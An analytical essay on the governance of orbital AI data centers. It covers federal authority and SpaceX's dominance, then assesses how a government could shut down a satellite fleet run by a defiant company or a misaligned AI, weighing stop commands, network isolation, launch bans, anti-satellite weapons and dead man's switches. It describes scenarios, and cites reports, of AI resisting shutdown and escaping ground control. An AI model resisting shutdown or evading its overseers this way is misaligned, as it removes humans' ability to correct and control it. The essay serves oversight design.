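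Ships with permissive flags still have to enter ports, where officials from stricter countries can inspect and detain them. A satellite can be inspected and held back like this only before launch, on the launch pad. National Law Review's article suggests basing authority on the operator's legal home and main place of business instead of its registry. This would help against companies that register in a permissive country but operate elsewhere, since a company can change its registry more easily than its engineers and customers. It would not help with an operator wholly based in a permissive country.

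### From towns and states to two federal agencies

Leicht's main point about authority is that it would move within the United States. Counties, states and local protesters all have some influence over a data center on the ground, but much less over one in orbit. He expects the FCC, the FAA and whoever governs a few launch sites and ground stations to make the important decisions.

One of those launch sites, SpaceX's in south Texas, is in Starbase, a city of about 1.5 square miles and some 500 residents. Its mayor is a SpaceX executive. Leicht says the company employs more than 4,000 people there and describes the place as close to sovereign as a facility in the United States can be. People who oppose a data center can put pressure on county commissioners, but they would have little influence on Starbase's government.

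The FAA arguably has more power over Starmind than the FCC, which licensed it. Regulators have approved 145 Starship launches a year. If each carried 100 satellites of 1.5 tonnes, the weight that Musk's figures imply, SpaceX could launch 14,500 a year. If the satellites last five years, the constellation would level off at about 72,500, even if Starship carried nothing else. That is less than the 100,000 satellites the FCC requires by 2035, and about 7% of the million it authorized. SpaceX cannot build Starmind as licensed unless the FAA lets it launch many times more often.

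The FAA's power would last as long as the constellation does, because SpaceX would have to replace a fifth of its satellites every year. A government could shrink the constellation by stopping launches, without touching the satellites in orbit. But about 80% of the satellites would still be working after one year, and half after two and a half years. Stopping launches would therefore be useless in an emergency, as is control over chip supply on the ground.

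Whether this concentration of authority makes AI easier or harder to control depends on who runs the agencies. A single FAA decision could hold back more computing power than a hundred county boards could, and a careful federal government could set shutdown and monitoring conditions for every launch. But when several governments have authority over a company, one government's mistake matters less because another can still act.

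The FCC's conduct so far gives some support to the pessimists. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, announced the license on X as a historic first that would help extend "America's lead in Super Intelligence". A regulator can promote an industry and still supervise it well, but the FCC has claimed no authority over what Carr was celebrating. Leicht proposes that the government require a system for remote oversight and shutdown before launch. He warns that this system would give great power to whoever controlled it, so he wants policymakers to decide in advance exactly how to govern it.

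Leicht probably overstates how much influence the states would lose. California and New York can still regulate companies that employ people or sell services there, wherever the chips are. He accepts this but expects AI companies to depend less on mass-market customers and human researchers over time. If he is wrong about either, states will keep more influence than he predicts, though they would still lose the influence that comes from having the machines on their territory.

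### Dependence on one company

The federal agencies would mostly be supervising a single firm, SpaceX. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, writes that Amazon Leo and OneWeb, the main rivals of SpaceX's Starlink, already buy launches from SpaceX. If SpaceX built the first large constellation of orbital data centers, AI companies might come to depend on it for computing power as well. Google was in talks with SpaceX about orbital data centers when Tokos wrote in June. Researchers she cites compare SpaceX's position to that of 17th-century chartered trading companies, which ran essential infrastructure and influenced diplomacy.

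Tokos doubts that the technology will work, and she objects partly because its promise alone adds to SpaceX's market power. Orbital data centers were prominent in the June 2026 share sale that valued the company at about $1.8 trillion, although SpaceX warned investors in its filings that the technology was unproven. She blames a system in which the FCC handles spectrum, the FAA handles launches and a third agency handles the government's own satellites, so no one examines the whole plan. She proposes a task force of all the agencies involved. That would improve the analysis, but the task force could not impose a condition unless one of its members already had the legal power to do so.

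SpaceX may not keep its lead. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, plans to launch data centers with the rocket company Relativity Space, and Jeff Bezos owns Blue Origin. Sam Altman of OpenAI has reportedly talked to the rocket maker Stoke Space about giving OpenAI its own launch capability (Rousseau and Sherrington, 2026, *Orbital data centres can complement terrestrial data centres*). Of these three rocket companies, only Blue Origin has a large rocket that has reached orbit, and none has a rocket that matches Starship. Orbital data centers are therefore likely to depend on SpaceX until at least the early 2030s.

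LaRivee and Petit want the government to review whether SpaceX has become a "defense-critical monopoly". They also worry about foreign influence, because Gulf state funds reportedly bought $15–17 billion of the shares in the June sale. Gulf investors reportedly anchored more than a fifth of the sale, but even $17 billion is less than 1% of the company's value. That is too little to give the funds any say over the satellites, and Musk's own control is a far larger factor.

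SpaceX would own every layer of Starmind, from the rocket to the ground stations. That could make oversight simpler, because the government would have a single company to contact. But if SpaceX refused an order, a court would have no independent utility to turn to. In data centers on the ground, the chips, building, power and network often belong to different companies, so if one refuses an order, a court can turn to another.

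The US government is also a SpaceX customer. NASA needs Starship for its Moon landings, and the military uses Starshield, the company's defense version of Starlink. An administration that grounded Starship to make SpaceX obey an order about its AI would also hold up its own Moon program.

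## Stopping a constellation that no longer obeys

Suppose that in the early 2030s a company like SpaceX has 10,000 satellites in orbit, each with a rack of 72 GPUs and able to run a frontier model by itself. Together their chips use about 1.5 gigawatts, less than half of the orbital total for 2031 in Forethought's slower scenario. The US government, which licensed the satellites, decides that an AI system running on them has to stop.

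A company might refuse a government order to shut down satellites that still work as designed. Its managers may think the order unlawful, or they may believe they are a few months from a decisive lead and prefer to argue in court while the chips keep running. Alternatively, the company may want to comply but be unable to, because a misaligned AI controls the satellites it runs on and they no longer respond to instructions from the ground. Leicht raises both possibilities and concludes that an unprepared government could do little about either. He is closer to being right about the second, because a misaligned AI has no managers whom a court could threaten, while a defiant company has offices, staff and bank accounts on Earth.

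### Which controls survive the move to orbit

The table compares the physical controls over a data center on the ground with those over the 10,000 satellites. The times are rough.

| Control | Who holds it in orbit | Speed on the ground | Speed in orbit | Effect in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Nobody | Seconds, then as long as backup fuel lasts | Impossible | None |
| Entering the site | Nobody | Minutes for staff, days with a warrant | Impossible | None |
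| Stop command | The operator | Minutes | Minutes | Stops every satellite that obeys, with no lasting damage |
| Cutting the network | The operator and countries with ground stations | Hours | Hours to days | Isolates the satellites, but their chips keep running |
| Ending launches and chip supply | Regulators and chipmakers | Years | Years | Shrinks the fleet by about 9% a year |
| Servicing craft | A few governments and companies | Not needed | Months or more | Stops one satellite at a time, with little debris |
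| Anti-satellite missiles | The United States, Russia, China and India | Not needed | Under an hour each, once ready | Destroys one satellite at a time and leaves debris |

The first two rows are the controls that outsiders can use on the ground without the operator's help, and neither is available in orbit. A satellite gets its power directly from the Sun, so no utility can cut it off.

Federal marshals could still reach the control rooms, the engineers and the credentials for commanding the satellites, because all of these are on the ground. Against a defiant company, this could work nearly as well as entering a data center, provided that some of the staff cooperate. It would achieve nothing against an AI that already ignores commands from the control room.

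### Command links and ground stations

A stop command is the best of these controls by almost every measure. In the design SpaceX described to the FCC, commands travel through Starlink and reach the computing satellites by laser, so an operator could order all 10,000 to stop within minutes. The order damages nothing, and the operator can reverse it the next day. It should stop the chips but not the steering, because the satellites have to keep avoiding collisions. According to National Law Review, satellites already do this without human review.

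*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a proposal for checking the decisions of AI on small satellites, is more pessimistic. It argues that an orbital data center spends 86 minutes of each orbit without human contact, so nobody can take it offline as they could with one on the ground. That figure applies to a satellite that communicates only with a ground station beneath it. A satellite that relays its traffic through Starlink would be in contact nearly all the time. Even without a relay, the gap would delay a stop command by up to an hour and a half, which would be a nuisance in an emergency but not a loss of control.

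Governments also license the radio frequencies that carry commands. FDD's *Spectrum Accessibility for Emergent Space Operations* (2026), a comment to the FCC from a Washington think tank, describes these frequencies as a requirement for operating any spacecraft. Revoking the licenses would still be a poor way to stop this fleet, because it would remove only SpaceX's backup route and the government might lose satellites it could otherwise have reached.

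Cutting the network is more promising. If a misaligned AI controlled the fleet, SpaceX could isolate it within hours by ordering its Starlink satellites to stop relaying the traffic, as long as they still followed its commands. If SpaceX refused to do this, the government would have to take over the network or close the ground stations one by one.

Other countries also have some control, because a country's authority over a satellite system can extend to the gateways and ground stations on its territory, according to CircleID. One host country can't isolate the fleet, because the lasers would route traffic to stations elsewhere. Together, the United States and its allies could close most of the ground network, but a single unfriendly country with compatible antennas could keep some of it open.

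Closing ground stations would also cut off Starlink's customers. Bernstein (2026), in *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine*, reports that a recent disruption left Ukrainian forces without a connection, and that security chiefs in the space industry responded by urging clear service terms and sovereign control. Whatever caused it, the disruption gives an idea of the harm a shutdown could do. A government would hesitate to cut off a network that an army at war depends on, and a company that expected this hesitation could resist for longer.

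Leicht doubts that ground stations give lasting leverage. He argues that losing them would reduce traffic for a while, but an operator could relocate the receivers, and the AI agents in orbit would hardly suffer. This understates the pressure on a company that sells computing to people on the ground, because it earns nothing from satellites that can't reach them. At the rental prices used for the cost comparison with the ground, 1.5 gigawatts of chips would earn about $66 million a day. A misaligned AI would need people to build new receivers for it. But Leicht is right that isolating the satellites doesn't switch them off, and he worries about an autonomous constellation that improves itself without any contact with Earth.

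That worry is more serious if the lasers between the satellites can carry data faster. A training run that uses 100,000 GPUs for three months takes 25,000 GPU-years. The fleet has 720,000 GPUs. But van Berkel estimated that training across satellites with today's 100-gigabit links would be about 400 times slower than on the ground. If that held here, the fleet would train only as fast as a 1,800-GPU data center on the ground, and the run would take about 14 years. With the 10-terabit links that Google wants, the fleet would train at about a quarter of ground speed, equivalent to 180,000 GPUs, and would finish the run in about seven weeks.

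These figures are crude, because training methods that need less communication would narrow the gap, and a system could make itself more capable without a full training run. Still, link speed appears to matter for control as well as for business. Isolation could contain a fleet with slow links for years but might do little to contain one with fast links. A regulator could require slow links before launch, which would cost a company little if it only wanted to sell inference.

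### Waiting for the satellites to wear out

A ban on new launches or on chip supply works only as fast as the satellites wear out. With 9% of the computing power lost each year, the share that remains after t years is

0.91^t

If the fleet loses 9% of its computing power each year, 75% will remain after three years. That is 1.1 gigawatts, or about 540,000 working GPUs. About half will remain after seven years. If the true loss were 20% a year, 51% would remain after three years.

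A cooperative operator would retire each satellite after about five years, which would empty the fleet faster, but a defiant company or a misaligned AI could ignore that schedule. Fading solar panels wouldn't prevent this. After ten years, a satellite with the spare panels in Forethought's design would still produce about two-thirds of the power its original chips needed, which is enough to run the 39% of them that would still work. Propellant might run out sooner, but nobody outside SpaceX knows how much its satellites will carry.

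The fleet would fall behind faster than data centers on the ground. If new chips improve by 20% a year, each surviving GPU would have 58% of the computing power of a new one after three years. If a quarter of the GPUs had also failed, the fleet would have 43% of the computing power of a new fleet of the same size. A launch ban is therefore a useful way to stop a dangerous fleet from growing or keeping up with newer hardware.

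A fleet that lost all support from Earth would shrink year after year and eventually disappear, because satellites of the planned kind can't make chips, repair themselves or build their own replacements. The chips come from a few factories on Earth, and the rockets launch from Earth. Even the repair robots in Turyshev's design would need a steady supply of cartridges from the ground. Leicht adds that the fleet would depend on Earth for solar panels too, and that China more or less monopolizes their supply chain.

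This dependence is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI in orbit could be permanently out of reach. But it holds only if people refuse to resupply the fleet. A misaligned AI that still had contact with the ground could offer valuable services, and a company or a foreign government might decide they were worth a few more launches. A launch ban would therefore work only if the fleet's contact with the ground were also cut off and every country with a suitable rocket joined the ban.

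### Craft that could reach a satellite

In January 2022 the Chinese spacecraft Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a higher orbit, out of the way of working ones. Two years earlier Northrop Grumman, an American aerospace company, had docked a craft with a commercial satellite to extend its life. So people can physically reach a satellite in orbit. In the online discussion of Forethought's study, one participant asked whether a robot could shut off an orbital data center's power by turning its solar panels away from the Sun or cutting the cables that collect their electricity.

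The obstacle is the number of satellites. Shijian-21 took several months to deal with one. All 10,000 satellites in the fleet would fit in one of the sun-synchronous rings SpaceX plans, so a servicing craft would need little propellant to move from one satellite to the next. Finishing in 100 days would still require 100 craft, each handling one satellite a day. Nobody has that many servicing craft, and none has worked that fast.

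Both satellites also stayed still for the docking. A satellite controlled by a misaligned AI might not, and as another participant in the discussion replied, every countermeasure leads to another. Servicing craft are therefore better suited to dealing with satellites that have gone silent after a failure than with an AI that resists. They would be useful for stopping a few especially important satellites, or for clearing up afterwards.

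The Outer Space Treaty lets the United States tow only satellites on its own registry. But a craft that can tow a dead satellite can also grab a rival's working one, so a government that built a hundred of them for AI safety would have to expect other militaries to prepare for attacks on their satellites.

### Anti-satellite weapons

The last resort is to destroy the satellites. The United States, Russia, China and India have each shot down one of their own satellites with a missile. This method is quick, needs nobody's cooperation and works whether a company or an AI is resisting the shutdown.

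It works on only one satellite at a time, though. The ship-launched missile that the US Navy used against a satellite in 2008 costs about $10 million. At the costs in Forethought's $100 scenario, a satellite with 150 kilowatts of chips would cost about $5 million, including launch. Shooting down all 10,000 would take around $100 billion of missiles to destroy $50 billion of satellites, and no country is known to have close to that many missiles. One participant in the discussion of Forethought's study guessed that the economics of the race in general favor whoever can launch satellites in bulk.

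Debris would be a bigger problem than the cost. In 2007 China destroyed a weather satellite at an altitude of about 860 kilometers, in the middle of the range that SpaceX has chosen for Starmind. The impact produced more than 3,000 trackable pieces, and most of them are still in orbit. Destroying 1% of the fleet in the same way would add about 300,000 pieces, several times the number of objects that the US military tracks today. LaRivee and Petit count nearly 18,000 satellites in orbit, and the debris would endanger all of those near these altitudes, as well as the rest of the fleet.

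Debris stays in orbit much longer at higher altitudes. The satellite that the United States shot down in 2008 was about 250 kilometers up, and its debris fell out of orbit within about a year and a half. A government that wanted to keep force as a realistic option would have a reason to keep AI satellites at low altitudes, where drag from the thin air brings debris down sooner. The FCC has instead allowed Starmind to use orbits up to 1,002 kilometers.

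Enough debris could start a chain reaction, known as Kessler syndrome, in which collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions. This would be a terrible way to stop an AI because the reaction could take years or decades to spread, nobody could direct it, and it would also hit unrelated weather and communications satellites. One participant in the discussion nevertheless suggested that it might be "a feature not a bug", since it would make it easier to destroy every data center in orbit.

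Weapons that disable a satellite without breaking it up, such as lasers that damage its sensors or panels, would avoid most of the debris. They could make force a far more practical option, but they have not been publicly proven against thousands of satellites at these altitudes. Disabled satellites would also stay in orbit, unable to avoid collisions, so disabling many at once would still create a debris hazard, though more slowly.

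### A castle on a hill

Much of the public argument is about a company that refuses to comply. One commenter on Forethought's study called an orbital data center "a castle on top of the biggest hill", and said its owner could do business with anyone on Earth and could be stopped only by a military strike. The commenter suspects this is one motive for building them. JURIST similarly argues that orbital AI systems cannot easily be shut down, sanctioned or inspected.

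One reply to the castle argument was that a state can still put pressure on a company through fines, sanctions and prosecution of the people in charge. A second was that the castle is beyond reach only if no one on Earth, including the company that owns it, can stop its work. Otherwise the state can threaten the owner. The replies are right about companies based in countries with working courts, where a judge can freeze accounts, forbid customers to pay and jail executives for contempt. JURIST is therefore wrong about sanctions, and its claim about shutdown holds only if the operator can no longer command the satellites.

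The castle argument is stronger where time is short or the government is weak. If the managers believed they needed only a few more weeks of computing to make the courts irrelevant, contempt proceedings might come too late. Flags of convenience could also weaken legal control. A commenter who had spent half a lifetime at sea warned that shipowners simply register elsewhere when a flag state objects, and Bermuda seems unlikely to police the satellites of a large American company registered there. The reply in the discussion was that a data center, unlike a ship dumping oil in mid-ocean, makes money by communicating with people on the ground, who can complain or cut the link.

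Project DISCO, a technology trade association's policy blog, calls for new rules that would prevent flags of convenience in space and, where possible, hold space operators to the same standards as those on the ground. It also calls for letting regulators make exceptions to rules they can't practicably enforce in space. A duty to let inspectors confirm that a model is off would be an obvious candidate for such an exception, even though it is one of the most important rules.

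### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model. A requirement that matters more for satellites is that each covered company would always have to maintain the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The department would have to make rules imposing this requirement within 90 days of the bill's passage.

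Leicht objects that a law passed after the fact is no help if nobody can reach the AI agents already running. That is a fair objection to the emergency order but not to the standing duty. If the duty applied before launch, a company that put a model on satellites it couldn't stop would break the law from the first day, even if nothing went wrong. The bill has no provision on satellites, but it doesn't exempt them, because the duty falls on the company wherever its machines are.

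Enforcement would be weaker in orbit. After an emergency order, the company must keep a copy of the model and its records and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic review. Nobody can inspect the satellites on site, so the department would depend on data that they sent down.

The bill covers companies that offer a model to others, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year and used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop it. A firm that only rents out satellites might fall outside this definition even if it held the command links. Its customer, the AI company, would then have the legal duty but could carry it out only by asking the satellite firm. A model that a company used only internally would not be covered either, and the lab in Leicht's example, on what it thinks is the final stretch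 to superintelligence, might keep its best model to itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close both gaps then, but it would be simpler for Congress to close them in the bill itself.

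The penalties are also small for a fleet of this size. Defying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $20 million a day, less than a third of the $66 million a day that 1.5 gigawatts of chips could earn at full use. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company could pay the fine and keep operating for a while. The bill's more serious threat is that the Secretary can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for an injunction, and a company that disobeyed the injunction would be in contempt of court.

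None of this settles what happens if the model itself resists being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already been caught trying to avoid being switched off. The bill would require companies to report such behavior as an incident within 15 days and would let the Secretary act on it. But a legal duty to have a shutdown mechanism helps only if the mechanism works, so the rules would have to specify how a company proves that its mechanism works against a system that resists. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues for legislating anyway, because no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems.

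As of late November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsors are Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in about a month. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it in January. He will be in a better position then, because Democrats will control the House and elected him chair of their caucus on November 18. Passage in December looks unlikely because the bill has not left committee, but a version of it in 2027 seems reasonably likely.

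### A switch that goes up with the satellite

Leicht wants governments to require a remote shutdown system before launch. He urges engineers to develop the necessary chip features soon, partly because the United States and China would need the same features to check each other's compliance with any AI treaty. For the "maximally paranoid", he adds a dead man's switch that would stop the chips automatically if they lost contact with the ground.

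An ordinary stop command can't reach the chips if the link is broken, so they keep running. A dead man's switch lets them run only while someone keeps renewing their permission, so a broken link stops them. If that permission lasted one day, the government could stop all 10,000 satellites within a day by not renewing it, whereas a launch ban would take seven years to stop half.

An accidental network outage that lasted longer than the permission would also stop the fleet, costing about $66 million a day in lost revenue and interrupting everyone who relied on the service. A permission that lasted a month would survive nearly any outage, but a misaligned AI could then keep running for up to a month after the government decided to stop it. A sensible rule would probably set a short limit for the largest models and a longer one for satellites that process images. The switch would also have to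 stop only the chips, because satellites that couldn't steer would be a collision hazard.

Either kind of switch can work against a misaligned AI only if it is as independent of the onboard software as a substation breaker is, and in orbit that independence has to come from the hardware. Nobody has yet shown that such a switch works on a satellite full of data-center chips, against a system that resists being shut down. But of the proposals for the second version of the case, it is the only one that would be fast, reach every satellite and leave no debris.

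As Leicht warns, the switch would also concentrate power, because whoever held it could turn off a large part of the world's AI, or threaten to. Sharing the switch between institutions would help, but each way of sharing it has a drawback. If two agencies can each stop the fleet alone, one can still act when the other fails, but either could abuse the power. If both have to agree, abuse is harder, but one slow or compromised agency can block a necessary shutdown. A middle course would allow one official to stop the fleet for a few days and require a court to extend the order. The Kill Switch Act instead lets an order stand unless the Secretary or an appeals court overturns it.

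There is less time to make such a decision than it seems, because the first Starmind satellite could fly in late 2027 under a license that apparently requires no way of stopping the chips. The best remaining chance to require one may be the debris plan that SpaceX still owes the FCC. Besides satellites that stop working, the plan could reasonably cover those that still work but no longer obey commands.

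SpaceX releases Starlink satellites at a low altitude and checks them for one to three days before they spend another 15 to 17 days climbing. A regulator could require each satellite to pass a shutdown test during those checks. A satellite that failed would still be low enough for the atmosphere to remove it fairly soon.

### Deterrence and war in orbit

Leicht also considers how a government could stop satellites that are not under its own authority. He argues that a reckless attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, could threaten other countries as much as a missile launch of unclear purpose. Countries might then deter one another from trying it by threatening to destroy the computing power involved. A doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rests on a similar premise for data centers on the ground. Because the threat works only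 if a country can carry it out, Leicht concludes that governments that expect AI in orbit should build large numbers of Earth-based anti-satellite weapons. He opposes weapons in space aimed at Earth.

He thinks the threat would be credible for two reasons. Satellites are easy targets, because nobody can hide them or put them in a bunker. The debris would also do the most harm to the country with the most satellites, which is the one the others would want to deter. He calls the result "mutually-assured Kessler syndrome" and admits that the weapons are imprecise, likely to escalate a conflict and sometimes suicidal. He also notes that they might make satellites so hard to insure that large-scale computing in orbit never happens, which countries without a space program might not mind.

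The argument has a gap, which Leicht partly concedes. Deterrence requires countries to know when a rival has crossed the line, and he doubts that recursive self-improvement would be a single visible event. From outside, a satellite training its own successor looks the same as one answering customers' questions, so a country might attack on a mistaken suspicion or hesitate until it was too late. The threat of attack also fades if one country launches satellites faster than its rivals can build missiles. Leicht fears that such a lead could become permanent because attacking the satellites would close space to the attacker as well.

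Deterrence also would not work on a misaligned AI that has already taken over a fleet, because it depends on governments and companies that can weigh a threat and change course. Against such an AI, the weapons could only be used to destroy the satellites, with the cost and debris problems described above. Building them at scale would also be hard to reconcile with the 2022 American pledge not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles, since a country can hardly rely on thousands of weapons it cannot fully test.

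The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks orbit would not be a refuge for data centers in wartime, because militaries already plan to jam, hack, blind or disable satellites in a crisis. Orbit had come to look safer after drones struck data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel. The effects of an attack in orbit could also spread further than those of one on the ground, since debris can threaten unrelated satellites for years, and a government might read the loss of one satellite as the start of a campaign against all its space systems.

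Two of the institute's four priorities would help directly in the hypothetical case. It wants governments to settle the wartime legal status of orbital data centers before anyone deploys them, and to set up crisis channels between states, cloud companies and satellite operators so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Chinese officials would want advance warning if the United States had to disable 10,000 of its own satellites. A third priority, tougher accountability for debris, would discourage the destruction of satellites in peacetime.

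The institute's remaining priority is mandatory cyber resilience and continuity of service, because orbital computing would be an attractive target. But protections that keep an enemy from interrupting a service may also make it harder for a government to stop. They also conflict with a dead man's switch, which deliberately interrupts service when its renewal signal stops. An enemy who could block that signal could turn off the fleet. Engineers can reduce the conflict by using strong authentication and several routes for the signal, but a regulator would still have to choose how much risk of a false shutdown to accept. It should accept a good deal of that risk for systems that run the most capable models.

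### The view that people are safer with AI in orbit

A commenter in another online discussion of Forethought's study called moving data centers and industry into space a win for AI safety, because it would separate AI from the only planet that people can live on. An AI might also find it easier to settle elsewhere than to fight people for the Earth.

This has some merit, because an orbital data center is a more isolated target than one on the ground. A reply to the castle argument pointed out that nobody lives next to it or could be taken hostage there, and that its owner can neither reinforce it nor easily repair it. A president might hesitate for days before bombing a building in Virginia with technicians inside, but wouldn't have to weigh any deaths before ordering a strike on a satellite. Debris reduces this advantage, though less so at low altitudes.

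However, being in orbit does little to isolate an AI as long as the satellites serve customers on the ground. An AI does its damage through networks, and a model 700 kilometers up can reach the same hospitals, banks and power stations as one in Virginia, with a delay of a few milliseconds. Distance would protect people only if the company cut the links, which would end its business.

The hope that an AI would settle peacefully in space assumes that it could maintain itself there, but a fleet that loses 9% of its computing power every year can't. Until someone builds chip factories off the Earth, an AI in orbit would need the ones on the ground, so it would have as much reason as any other AI to care who controls them.
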